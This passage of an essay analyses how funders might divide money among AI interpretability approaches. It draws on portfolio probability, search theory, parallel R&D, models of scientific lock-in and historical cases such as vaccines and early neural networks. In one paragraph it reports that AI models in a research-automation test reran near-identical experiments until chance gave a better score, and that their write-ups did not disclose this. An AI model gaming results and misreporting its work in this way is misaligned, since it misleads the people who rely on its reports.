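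Nobody relies on an interpretability grant for income, and one reliable way to catch a deceptive model would make up for three failed approaches. Low variance can even mean that success is unlikely. If *P* is the chance of at least one success, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.09 when *P* is 10% and 0.24 when *P* is 40%. A funder who minimised variance would choose the 10% chance over the 40% chance, and would prefer a project that was certain to fail to either, because its variance is zero.

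Variance still matters to a foundation whose trustees might close the programme after a run of failures. But most of the case for splitting the budget has to come from how research works.

### Four reasons to split

Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being workable. Each $5 million project on a workable approach has a 40% chance of producing a useful tool, and every project on an unworkable one fails. A single project therefore has a 20% chance of success, and a funder with $20 million can pay for four.

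| Use of the $20 million | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Four projects on one approach | 44% |
| Two projects on each of two approaches | 54% |
| One project on each of four approaches | 59% |
| A $1 million pilot of each approach, then three projects on one that proves workable | 74% |

Diminishing returns are one reason to split. On a single approach, the chance of success rises from 20% with one project to 32% with two, 39% with three and 44% with four. The fourth project adds only about 4 points because it can't help if the approach is unworkable and may be redundant if it is workable. No amount of money can raise a single approach's chance above 50%. Splitting helps because of this ceiling. If every project had an independent 20% chance regardless of approach, four projects on one approach would give 59%, the same as splitting them.

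Splitting also helps because the funder needs only one success. Four projects produce 0.8 successes on average whether or not they share an approach, so a funder who valued every success equally would have no preference. But if all four share an approach, they produce an average of 1.6 successes when it works, some of which the funder doesn't need, and none when the approach fails.

Learning from pilots is worth more than either in this example. The pilots cost $4 million, leaving enough for three full projects, yet the chance of at least one success rises to 74%. The 74% figure depends on a pilot always revealing whether an approach is workable, which is far too optimistic for interpretability. An imperfect pilot can still be valuable if the funder is willing to act on the result.

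The remaining reason to split the budget is that approaches can complement each other. Gurnee and colleagues needed dictionary features to find the curve that Claude uses to count characters, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check what their written descriptions suggested. In such cases, two successes are worth more than twice as much as one. But if neither approach is useful without the other, both have to succeed, and two independent 20% chances become a single 4% chance.

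### When approaches share an assumption

The 59% figure depends on the four approaches being independent. Each has an 80% chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Now suppose that all four depend on one shared condition, which has a 50% chance of holding, and that each succeeds 40% of the time when it does. Each approach still has a 20% chance, but the chance of at least one success is

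0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.44

Four grants with different names may amount to only one bet, leaving the funder with the same result as four projects on one approach.

Interpretability approaches share several conditions of this kind. SAEs, linear probes and steering vectors all work best if features lie along directions. Monitors that read the chain of thought all need models to keep reasoning in readable text. Any method developed on today's transformers could fail if companies change the architecture. These conditions can hold partially, so a real portfolio probably falls between 44% and 59%.

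An approach that doesn't share the condition can therefore be worth funding even if it looks weak. Suppose a funder already supports three approaches that share the condition, with a 39% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding a fourth that also shares it, and has a 20% chance of success by itself, raises the total to 44%. An independent approach would raise the total more than that if its own chance of success is above about 7%. Funders who rank proposals by their individual chances of success would usually miss this.

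### Where the next $20 million should go

Most funders arrive after others have already spent money. As an illustration, suppose that the chance of success for either of two independent approaches, A and B, is

*p*(*x*) = 0.5(1 − e^(−*x*/40))

where *x* is the total spent on that approach in millions of dollars. A already has $80 million and B has nothing. The funder has $20 million.

| Use of the $20 million | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
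|---|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 43% | 0% | 43% |
| All to A | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| All to B | 43% | 20% | 54% |

The grant to B adds about 11 points and the grant to A adds less than 3, although A remains far more likely to succeed. If the funder thinks B is less promising than A and lowers B's ceiling from 50% without changing the shape of its curve, B remains the better choice until its ceiling falls below about 12%.

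This result also depends on independence. If the 50% ceiling represents a single condition that A and B share, a grant to either one brings the total to 46%, so B no longer has an advantage.

The funder in this example should give all $20 million to B, because even the last dollar would add more there than the first would add to A. A small funder can make the whole field more diverse by putting everything into one neglected approach, but a funder large enough to supply most of the field's money has to split its own budget. Causal abstraction is more likely than sparse dictionaries to be in B's position, because it has few researchers and no named philanthropic backer.

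A funder also has to predict what other donors will do. If another donor is about to give B $80 million, the two approaches will soon be level and there is no longer a case for favouring B. If that donor would withdraw on hearing that B had found support, the funder's grant to B in effect pays for whatever the donor funds instead.

### When small grants achieve nothing

The curve for A and B assumes that the first dollar is the most productive, but some research needs a team, a large training run or several years of work before it can produce anything. Suppose the first $30 million spent on any approach has no chance of success, and the same curve starts after that. With $80 million already spent, A then has a 36% chance. Another $20 million raises it to 41%, while $20 million for B achieves nothing, so the money is now better spent on A.

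With more money it reverses again. Once the funder has about $44 million, B becomes the better choice, and with $50 million the chance of at least one success is 48% if the money goes to B and 46% if it goes to A. A minimum scale also changes how someone should divide a new budget among approaches that nobody has funded yet:

| Division of $80 million | No minimum | Minimum of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
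| All to one approach | 43% | 36% |
| $40 million to each of two | 53% | 21% |
| $20 million to each of four | 58% | 0% |

Funders should therefore ask applicants for the smallest budget that could produce an informative result, and be suspicious of an even split that gives everyone less than their minimum. Researchers taking the geometric approach can repeat a steering experiment on an open model for perhaps $50,000. A group that wants to train a series of readable models needs millions, and a tenth of the money would probably produce less than a tenth of the benefit. A funder who can't afford the minimum could join with others, promise the money over several years, or choose an approach that works on a smaller scale.

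### Which approach to try first

If a funder can wait for one result before paying for the next project, the order matters. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a searcher facing several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward and costs something to open, and the searcher can finally keep only the best reward found. In the simplest case, a box contains a reward *R* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and costs *c* to open. Its reservation value is

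*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

A box's reservation value, *z*, is the reward already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The searcher should open boxes in order from highest *z* to lowest, and stop on finding a reward greater than the *z* of every box still closed.

Suppose two research projects each cost $20 million and have an expected benefit of $40 million, for an expected net benefit of $20 million each. The safe project has an 80% chance of a $50 million benefit, while the risky one has a 20% chance of a $200 million benefit.

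| Project | *p* | *R* | *c*/*p* | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Risky | 0.2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Starting with the risky project is worth $36 million on average. If it succeeds, the funder stops and saves the cost of the safe one. Starting with the safe project is worth only $32 million, because the funder will want to try the risky one whether or not the safe one succeeds.

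The rule can favour starting with a project that looks worse in almost every way. Weitzman's example compares two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha is cheaper and faster, and has a higher expected reward. If the research department could try only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 by itself, while omega is worth only 19.7. If it can try both, the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

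This argument supports a long shot only if its reward is larger, though funders sometimes take it as a general argument for long shots. If every approach would deliver the same thing, such as a detector that catches a given share of lies, *R* is the same for all of them and the rule favours the highest chance of success per dollar. This makes Gao's hope of fully understanding a model a better candidate for early funding than a detector that is merely unlikely to work.

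Weitzman lists several complications that the rule leaves out, and two matter here. The first is that when rewards are correlated, opening one box reveals something about the others, which is probably a reason to open it sooner. An assumption shared by several approaches is therefore worth testing early, even though it weakens the portfolio. For example, a decisive test of whether important features lie along directions would inform decisions about SAEs, probes and steering. The second is that some projects produce benefits while the search continues. It can then make sense to start with a cheap, safe project that nobody expects to be the final choice, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought.

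### Trying several at once

Waiting for each result saves money but takes time. The economist Richard Nelson studied this trade-off for the US Air Force, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through his example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of turning out well. If it does, finishing the aircraft costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

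Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper on average than building one, because the second makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a bad design. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, building up to three prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. The last two columns below add the cost of delay to the cost of development.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Total if delay costs $0.25 million a month | Total if delay costs $1 million a month |
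|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 104.5 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 100.7 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 102.4 | 137.3 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 96.8 | 146.1 |

Funding three approaches at once is better than funding them in sequence only when delay would do a lot of harm. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Early interpretability research fits this description quite well, since testing an idea on an open model costs little compared with building it into a large company's safety procedures.

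In simulations where each trial had only a 1% chance of success, Scherer found that spreading trials over two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once. A third or fourth round added little. The simulated researchers learned nothing from their failures, and the case for rounds is stronger if real teams learn from theirs. But if teams can learn from each other while they work, that favours funding them at the same time.

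The best-known parallel programme built the first atomic bombs. American officials initially supported five ways of producing the fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. Expert opinion about which was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites at the end of 1941, but they proved too difficult to develop at the time, and officials cancelled the planned plant within a year. If officials had funded only one of the favourites, they might have chosen centrifuges. However, the programme had a wartime budget, and hardly any philanthropist could afford to lose that much money on failed approaches.

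### How scientists divide themselves

A funder may not need to arrange any of this if researchers spread out by themselves. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can lead them to do so. Suppose ten researchers work on a method with a 60% chance of success and would share the credit equally. Each can expect 6% of the credit. A researcher who moves alone to a rival method with a 20% chance of success can expect 20%. Moving therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks the rival is much less likely to work, and it leaves the community better protected if the first method fails.

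Truth-seekers who all followed the best evidence would stay on the favoured method. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises Kitcher as concluding that fame-seeking scientists may produce more successful science than pure truth-seekers. Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. The rule discourages people from joining a crowded approach, where they would probably finish second.

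These incentives work only if a researcher can wait for the credit. Someone who needs a salary for the next three years may prefer the crowded method because that is where the jobs are. The argument also assumes that other scientists will recognise a success, which is doubtful when researchers in the field still disagree about how to score results. A funder who supports people on the less popular method removes part of the penalty for moving there.

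Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, asked what happens when scientists learn from one another. In Zollman's 2010 model, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods looks better so far, then updates their beliefs about the methods' success rates using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone sees everyone's results, an unlucky run can lead the whole community to drop the better method. They then get no new results from it that could show their mistake.

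Communities in the model were more likely to choose correctly if they shared less information, or if their members began with opinions that took a lot of evidence to change. Communities with both features could disagree indefinitely. Zollman therefore favoured transient diversity, in which a community explores rival methods long enough to compare them properly and then settles on the best. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many apparently unrelated ways of improving group decisions work by preserving a variety of solutions for longer.

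Later work has weakened the advice to communicate less. In 2017 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor pointed out that restricting communication helps mainly on hard problems, where good data are scarce and withholding them is most wasteful. The size of the benefit also depends on the model's settings, and a real community can rarely tell which settings describe it. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* uses a different kind of simulation to examine whether transient diversity is decisive for efficient research.

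Critics have also questioned Zollman's historical example. In the usual account, a large 1954 study convinced doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they stopped looking for the bacteria that cause most ulcers. An analysis of earlier medical literature suggests that doctors had largely given up on the bacterial theory before the study appeared. If so, too much communication about one study did not cause the mistake.

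Even if these objections are right, a community can still stop testing a good method too early, and funders can use grants to keep people testing it without hiding anyone's results. Such grants should have an end date, because funding a method regardless of the evidence makes disagreement permanent. Whether interpretability researchers are likely to abandon good methods in this way depends partly on how strongly a method's early popularity reinforces itself.

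### The vaccine portfolio of 2020

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme for COVID-19 vaccines, illustrates several of these principles. Its leaders wanted two vaccine candidates for each of several technologies, so that a flaw in one technology or company would not cause the whole programme to fail. By the end of 2020 the government had committed more than $10 billion to six main candidates.

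| Technology | Candidate | Outcome in the US |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer–BioNTech | Authorised in December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorised in February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca–Oxford | Never authorised, though widely used elsewhere |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi–GSK | Never authorised; delayed by weak responses in older people |

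Regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine before 2020, whereas protein vaccines had a long record. If the government had cautiously backed only protein vaccines, it would have waited 19 months longer for its first success. Backing only mRNA would have worked very well, but nobody could be sure of that in the spring of 2020. Nelson's argument for working in parallel was unusually strong here because delay was so harmful. The government even paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked.

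The portfolio was less diverse than it looked. All six candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If that had been a poor target, most or all of them could have failed together. Officials had good evidence for the target from research on related viruses, so the shared risk was reasonable to take. The risk is easy to overlook now because the target worked.

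A large parallel programme is harder to justify for interpretability than for vaccines. A second or third vaccine was useful even after the first succeeded, because no company could supply everyone. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers also showed clearly within months whether a vaccine worked. Interpretability has no comparable trial, so a funder who backs six approaches may still not know after two years which of them has worked. The funder may therefore have to pay for better tests before funding a sixth approach.

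### Short deadlines and AI labour

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

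Faster progress gives a funder less time before models become capable enough to be dangerous. A level of ability that was five years away at the old pace is two and a half years away at twice the pace and about three and a half at 1.4 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully improve themselves less than a year away.

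Short deadlines shift money towards approaches that can deliver soon. Suppose a patient programme has a 40% chance of success after five years and a quick one has a 20% chance after two. If the quick one will certainly finish in time, the patient one is more likely to succeed in time only if the chance of having five years is above 50%. A short deadline therefore favours probes, audits and written descriptions of activations over a long series of readable models. Weitzman likewise expects a binding deadline to favour less risky options, because a searcher who has time for only a few attempts can't count on trying the safe option later.

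Deadlines also leave less time to try approaches one after another. A funder who would have waited for the results of one method before paying for the next should now fund both at once, provided that both can finish. The portfolio will then have fewer slow projects and more simultaneous ones. METR's range is wide enough that some slow work still deserves support. METR also measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined ones may be slower.

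AI labour could offset the shorter deadline by speeding up interpretability as well. But the evidence so far suggests that agents help much more with running experiments than with inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gains, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 failed to improve performance.

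Newer models that had probably seen the published method came closer but still didn't match it, so carrying out an idea can be an obstacle, as can coming up with one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from two unpublished research projects. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

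Cheaper engineering favors splitting the budget among more approaches. In the example with A and B, suppose AI halves the cost of all new research. The next $20 million then raises the chance of at least one success to 48% if it goes to A and 61% if it goes to B, so B's lead grows from about 8 percentage points to 14. Minimum budgets should fall too, which would let small funders support approaches they could not afford before.

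Agents will help most where they can check their own progress, such as in searching for circuits that score well on a benchmark or training probes on labelled examples. They will help less with deciding what the basic units of a model's reasoning are, or what would count as understanding one. A funder should therefore spend less on people who tune existing methods and more on people who work on these conceptual questions, whichever approach they belong to.

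People will also have to check what the agents produce. Both models in Epoch AI's test reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and neither write-up made this clear. If an agent's project uses $5,000 of computing and a researcher paid $200,000 a year needs a week to check it, the checking adds almost $4,000. The number of approaches a funder can try at once may then depend more on how many researchers are willing to do this checking than on the price of computing.

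## Whether interpretability research can get stuck on one approach

Zollman's simulated scientists sometimes abandoned the better of two methods after an unlucky run of results. A field can also neglect a good method without any misleading results, because methods become more useful as more people work on them. A researcher who starts on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) today can use public dictionaries and tested code, and can get help from colleagues who know the common mistakes. With a method that has few users, the same researcher would first have to build the tools and discover the mistakes, so they may sensibly choose SAEs even if the other method would be better with the same support.

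### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur modelled this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order.

In the example below, each newcomer values the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, and adds 1 to each technology's value for every person already using it.

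| Newcomer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Users of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth newcomer prefers B but chooses A anyway, and everyone who comes later will also choose A. If the third, fourth and fifth newcomers had preferred B, B would have won instead. Once either technology leads by three, all later newcomers choose it, and this happens after nine newcomers on average.

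How quickly a field settles on one method depends heavily on how much each user adds to the method's value for later users. In the economic historian Douglas Puffert's version of the model (*Path Dependence*), each user adds only 0.1, so the winner needs a lead of 21. Reaching that lead takes 441 newcomers on average, which is the square of 21. A field of a few hundred people could therefore still be open if shared tools matter little compared with researchers' own preferences, or it could have settled on a method years ago if shared tools matter a lot.

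Neither technology is better for everyone in this example, so lock-in does little harm. Arthur also considered a case where lock-in is harmful. Suppose A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each existing user, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each existing user. The first newcomer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If 100 people all adopt A, they get a total value of 1,495, compared with the 1,885 they would have got if they had all adopted B.

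A funder could prevent this by paying newcomers to use B until it attracted people without a subsidy. That would cost about 63 units if the funder started at the beginning, and about 207 if A already had 50 users. Offering each newcomer 3 units would fail even at the beginning, because B would still be worth only 7 to the first newcomer. Arthur similarly concluded in an early version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that small subsidies can't revive a technology that has fallen far behind and that timing is crucial. Arthur also warned that nobody may know how good the neglected technology would become, and that exploring many unknown paths is expensive.

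Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that people who can foresee the better outcome have a reason to bring it about. The owner of B could sell it cheaply at first and recover the loss later. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee which technology will be better, especially when both are new. In research, a funder is one of the few who could act as the owner would, but funders have the same trouble foreseeing which approach will pay off.

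Even the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies in which the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of no more than 2% to 6%. So even if luck helped SAEs become popular, that alone wouldn't show that researchers had missed something better.

Arthur's model also leaves out two things that make lock-in less likely in research. Researchers can change methods, while the model's newcomers keep their first choice. And a crowded method can become less attractive, because the easy problems run out and more people share the credit, as in Kitcher's example. Arthur showed that competing technologies share the market when each becomes less valuable as more people adopt it. Popularity makes an interpretability method more attractive in some ways and less attractive in others, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

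### What popularity does for a method

Training can favour one method, as the history of the QWERTY keyboard suggests. According to the economic historian Paul David, typing schools happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Training programmes for interpretability researchers could have this effect if mentors teach the method they know and laboratories hire people who have used it. Reviewers can strengthen the effect by favouring work they know how to judge, a bias Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its own list of research areas.

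A detail of a benchmark's scoring can decide which method wins, and the organisers may never notice. Suppose a benchmark penalises each active dictionary entry by 0.1, as in the circle example, and lower scores are better. A researcher taking the geometric approach submits a single block that covers the circle's plane. If the organisers count the block as one entry, it scores 0.1 and does as well as a very large SAE. If they count it as two because a plane has two dimensions, it scores 0.2 and loses to an SAE with only seven entries.

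Hardware can also affect which approach succeeds. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined that term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Suitable chips for neural networks took decades to arrive. A more recent example is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to handle rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users.

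SAEs suit current AI chips because they consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which the chips do efficiently. The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues train suit them poorly because their zeros are scattered irregularly through the weights. Hooker listed this kind of sparsity among the techniques that the hardware of 2020 could not exploit. The chips may therefore account for some of the extra compute these models need. But *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on what current chips do well can also speed up progress, as it did for deep learning.

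### Do large fields stop renewing themselves?

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations among them. They sorted the papers into 241 subjects and compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

Chu and Evans measured how closely a subject's 50 most cited papers kept their ranking from one year to the next. The correlation was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. They also checked whether later papers cited a new paper without citing the earlier work it built on, a sign that the new paper had displaced that work. By this measure, 49% of papers were disruptive at the smaller size and 13% at the larger. They suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers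 they already know, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any of them to get enough attention to spread.

Comparing large subjects with small ones overstates the effect of size, since they also differ in other ways. When Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared each subject with itself and allowed for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by only 0.09. A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, while the comparison between subjects gives 0.49. Chu and Evans also say that they can't rule out other causes, and that a stable list of famous papers doesn't prove stagnation. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, though few people would call that field stagnant.

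Interpretability is near the small end of this range. Lee and colleagues found 447 papers from 2025 that mentioned the linear representation hypothesis, so the whole field is unlikely to publish tens of thousands a year. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a field of a few hundred people to get stuck because of its size. However, interpretability researchers send much of their work to general machine-learning conferences, where reviewers have far more to read. If overload is what causes large fields to get stuck, interpretability could get stuck too, despite being small.

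### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A small field may be more vulnerable to the influence of a few people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

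After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. After five years, that gain had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of papers in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase.

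The stars do not seem to have excluded outsiders deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government grant panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Where the star had written an above-average share of the subfield's papers, outside work rose by about 13%, compared with 6.5% elsewhere. Outside work grew less in subfields where researchers agreed closely on questions and methods, though this difference was not statistically significant.

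These subfields are much closer in size to interpretability than the subjects Chu and Evans studied were. The typical one contained 58 papers by the time the star died. But they were all in the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. The newcomers also wrote less on other topics, so their total output did not rise. It is also unclear whether a star's influence is bad for science, because it may help a young field build on shared assumptions. A funder can reasonably conclude that outsiders may stay away from a good problem because of who already works on it, even if nobody turns them away.

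### Signs of lock-in in interpretability

After Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided to stop pursuing complete reverse engineering, Dan Hendrycks argued that the approach had dominated the field for years and that its disappointing results were foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" and singled out the deference shown to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered much of the approach. Hendrycks had left interpretability off a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, so this was not hindsight. But people may follow a leading researcher because they find the arguments convincing, and Hendrycks's criticism doesn't distinguish that from deference.

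Nanda's team offers better evidence, because it was criticising its own work when it concluded that SAEs did not justify the field's investment in them. The team also admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to elaborate and intellectually satisfying methods. This is a different problem from lock-in, since better tools for a rival method may not change many minds if researchers choose SAEs because they enjoy working on them.

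Counting papers by method would show how concentrated the field is, but the available counts are poor. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) includes 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026, but it covers only sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so it can't show their share of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers circuits, SAEs and steering but excludes black-box methods, so any shares calculated from it would leave those methods out. Keyword searches are also unreliable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned only 24 papers in Web of Science, a large citation database, and that broader searches brought in papers about mechanisms in other sciences.

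Judging by Arb Research's survey, sparse coding makes up roughly a third of the work. It accounts for 44 of the 132 papers and posts the survey listed under the seven agendas closest to the four approaches. That is a large share for one agenda, but in Arthur's model the winner's share eventually approaches 100%.

### Signs that the field can change course

Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs less than two years after the 2023 Anthropic paper that made the method popular. Nanda had worked extensively on SAEs by then. He co-authored 12 of the sparse coding papers listed in Shallow Review, more than a quarter of the total. In the life sciences, that kind of prominence was associated with fewer outsiders entering the field, but Nanda publicly questioned the method. Shallow Review also links to five critiques of it, so newcomers can easily find the case against it.

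The leading companies no longer share one aim. Gao's group at OpenAI still hopes to understand models completely, Nanda's team has given up that goal, and researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have worked on written descriptions and plain neurons. This much variety among the best-funded teams shows that the field is not stuck on dictionaries.

But these examples come from people who can change methods fairly easily. A company researcher keeps the same salary and computers after switching. A doctoral student three years into a thesis on SAEs, or a professor whose grant names the method, would lose much more, so academic groups could stay with SAEs long after the companies have moved on. The quick change also fits Hendrycks's charge. If people took up SAEs because leading researchers did, they may be dropping them for the same reason, and the next favourite could be just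 as hard to question.

### How to tell lock-in from reasonable agreement

A funder could start by asking researchers which approach they would choose if every approach had equally good tools, training and job prospects. If most people working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would still choose them, their choice probably reflects their view of the evidence. If many would switch, they are staying because a popular method offers better tools, training or jobs. The survey should be anonymous, and it should compare newcomers with people who have spent years on a method and so have more reason to defend it.

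Researchers' behaviour would be more convincing evidence of lock-in than their opinions. If they had converged on SAEs through reasonable agreement, those with similar information would move away at similar rates after the negative results of 2025. If they were locked in, those with the most to lose would move last, even if they privately accepted the results. A funder could test this by recording what a few hundred authors worked on before and after the results, and whether they had built SAE tools or held a grant that named the method.

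An experiment could separate the effect of support from the merits of a method. A training programme could randomly assign half of 60 volunteers to a neglected approach, such as causal abstraction, and half to SAEs, and give both groups equally good code, mentors and computing. After a year, judges who did not know the purpose of the experiment would compare the groups' work. If it was equally good, a lack of support has probably kept people away from the neglected approach. If the neglected approach produced clearly worse work, the majority may have been right to choose SAEs. The organisers should not judge the approach by how many volunteers stay with it, since people might leave a good method because it offers no jobs.

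Research on the dispute over neurons may answer this sooner. If inneratom-ai's planned labelling study confirms that most neurons have one main function, the field may have spent years building dictionaries while neglecting a cheaper method. That result alone would not show that lock-in caused the delay, because researchers now label neurons with far better language models than they had in 2023, when neurons looked unreadable. Someone would also have to repeat the new analysis with the tools available then. If most neurons are readable with those tools too, the field could have discovered this years earlier.

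## What became of neglected approaches in other fields

Supporters of neglected approaches often cite neural networks, which most AI researchers had written off by 1970 and which now underlie all the leading AI systems. They also often cite messenger RNA, which few funders wanted to support before it became the basis for COVID-19 vaccines. To learn from these cases, a funder needs to know who paid for the work, how much it cost and what evidence was available at the time. Because people remember these cases for their success, the funder also needs to look at unpopular work that failed.

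### How neural networks lost their funding

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist funded by the US Office of Naval Research, showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network that had learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field. It was correct 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The perceptron could not have told squares from triangles placed at random (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

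The Navy office typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA, the military agency now called DARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or millions, and it supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the decade from 1964. It concentrated this money on a few centres that worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them with explicit rules. Those centres also had the best computers, while a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had no computer for simulations until 1964.

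Most groups working on neural networks had left the field before the 1969 publication of *Perceptrons*, the book often blamed for the field's decline. The Stanford Research Institute's funding for this work ran out in 1966, and its researchers moved to robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University was applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. Frank Rosenblatt had already failed to get larger grants, partly because military funders increasingly wanted quick practical benefits, which he did not offer. In the book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, proved that networks with a single trainable layer had serious limits. For networks with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the work would be sterile.

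Olazaran argues that the symbolic side won because it had more allies and resources, not because the technical evidence settled the dispute. This may understate the technical problem, since nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt from the Navy office, thought a large machine would be pointless with the hardware of the time. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there later, had heard many researchers ask for just one more year and one more million dollars. Both officials had good reasons for caution, even though Rosenblatt's general idea later succeeded.

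In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The resulting *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) criticized robotics most harshly, though histories sometimes treat it as another blow to neural networks. Lighthill saw some value in neural network models of the brain, provided researchers learned the biology. According to an overview published with it, the report caused a loss of confidence in British AI that lasted almost a decade.

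Lighthill spent only two months on his report and, as McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, said he had no previous acquaintance with the field. The report called machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s, neural networks developed at Bell Labs were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

### Who kept neural networks alive

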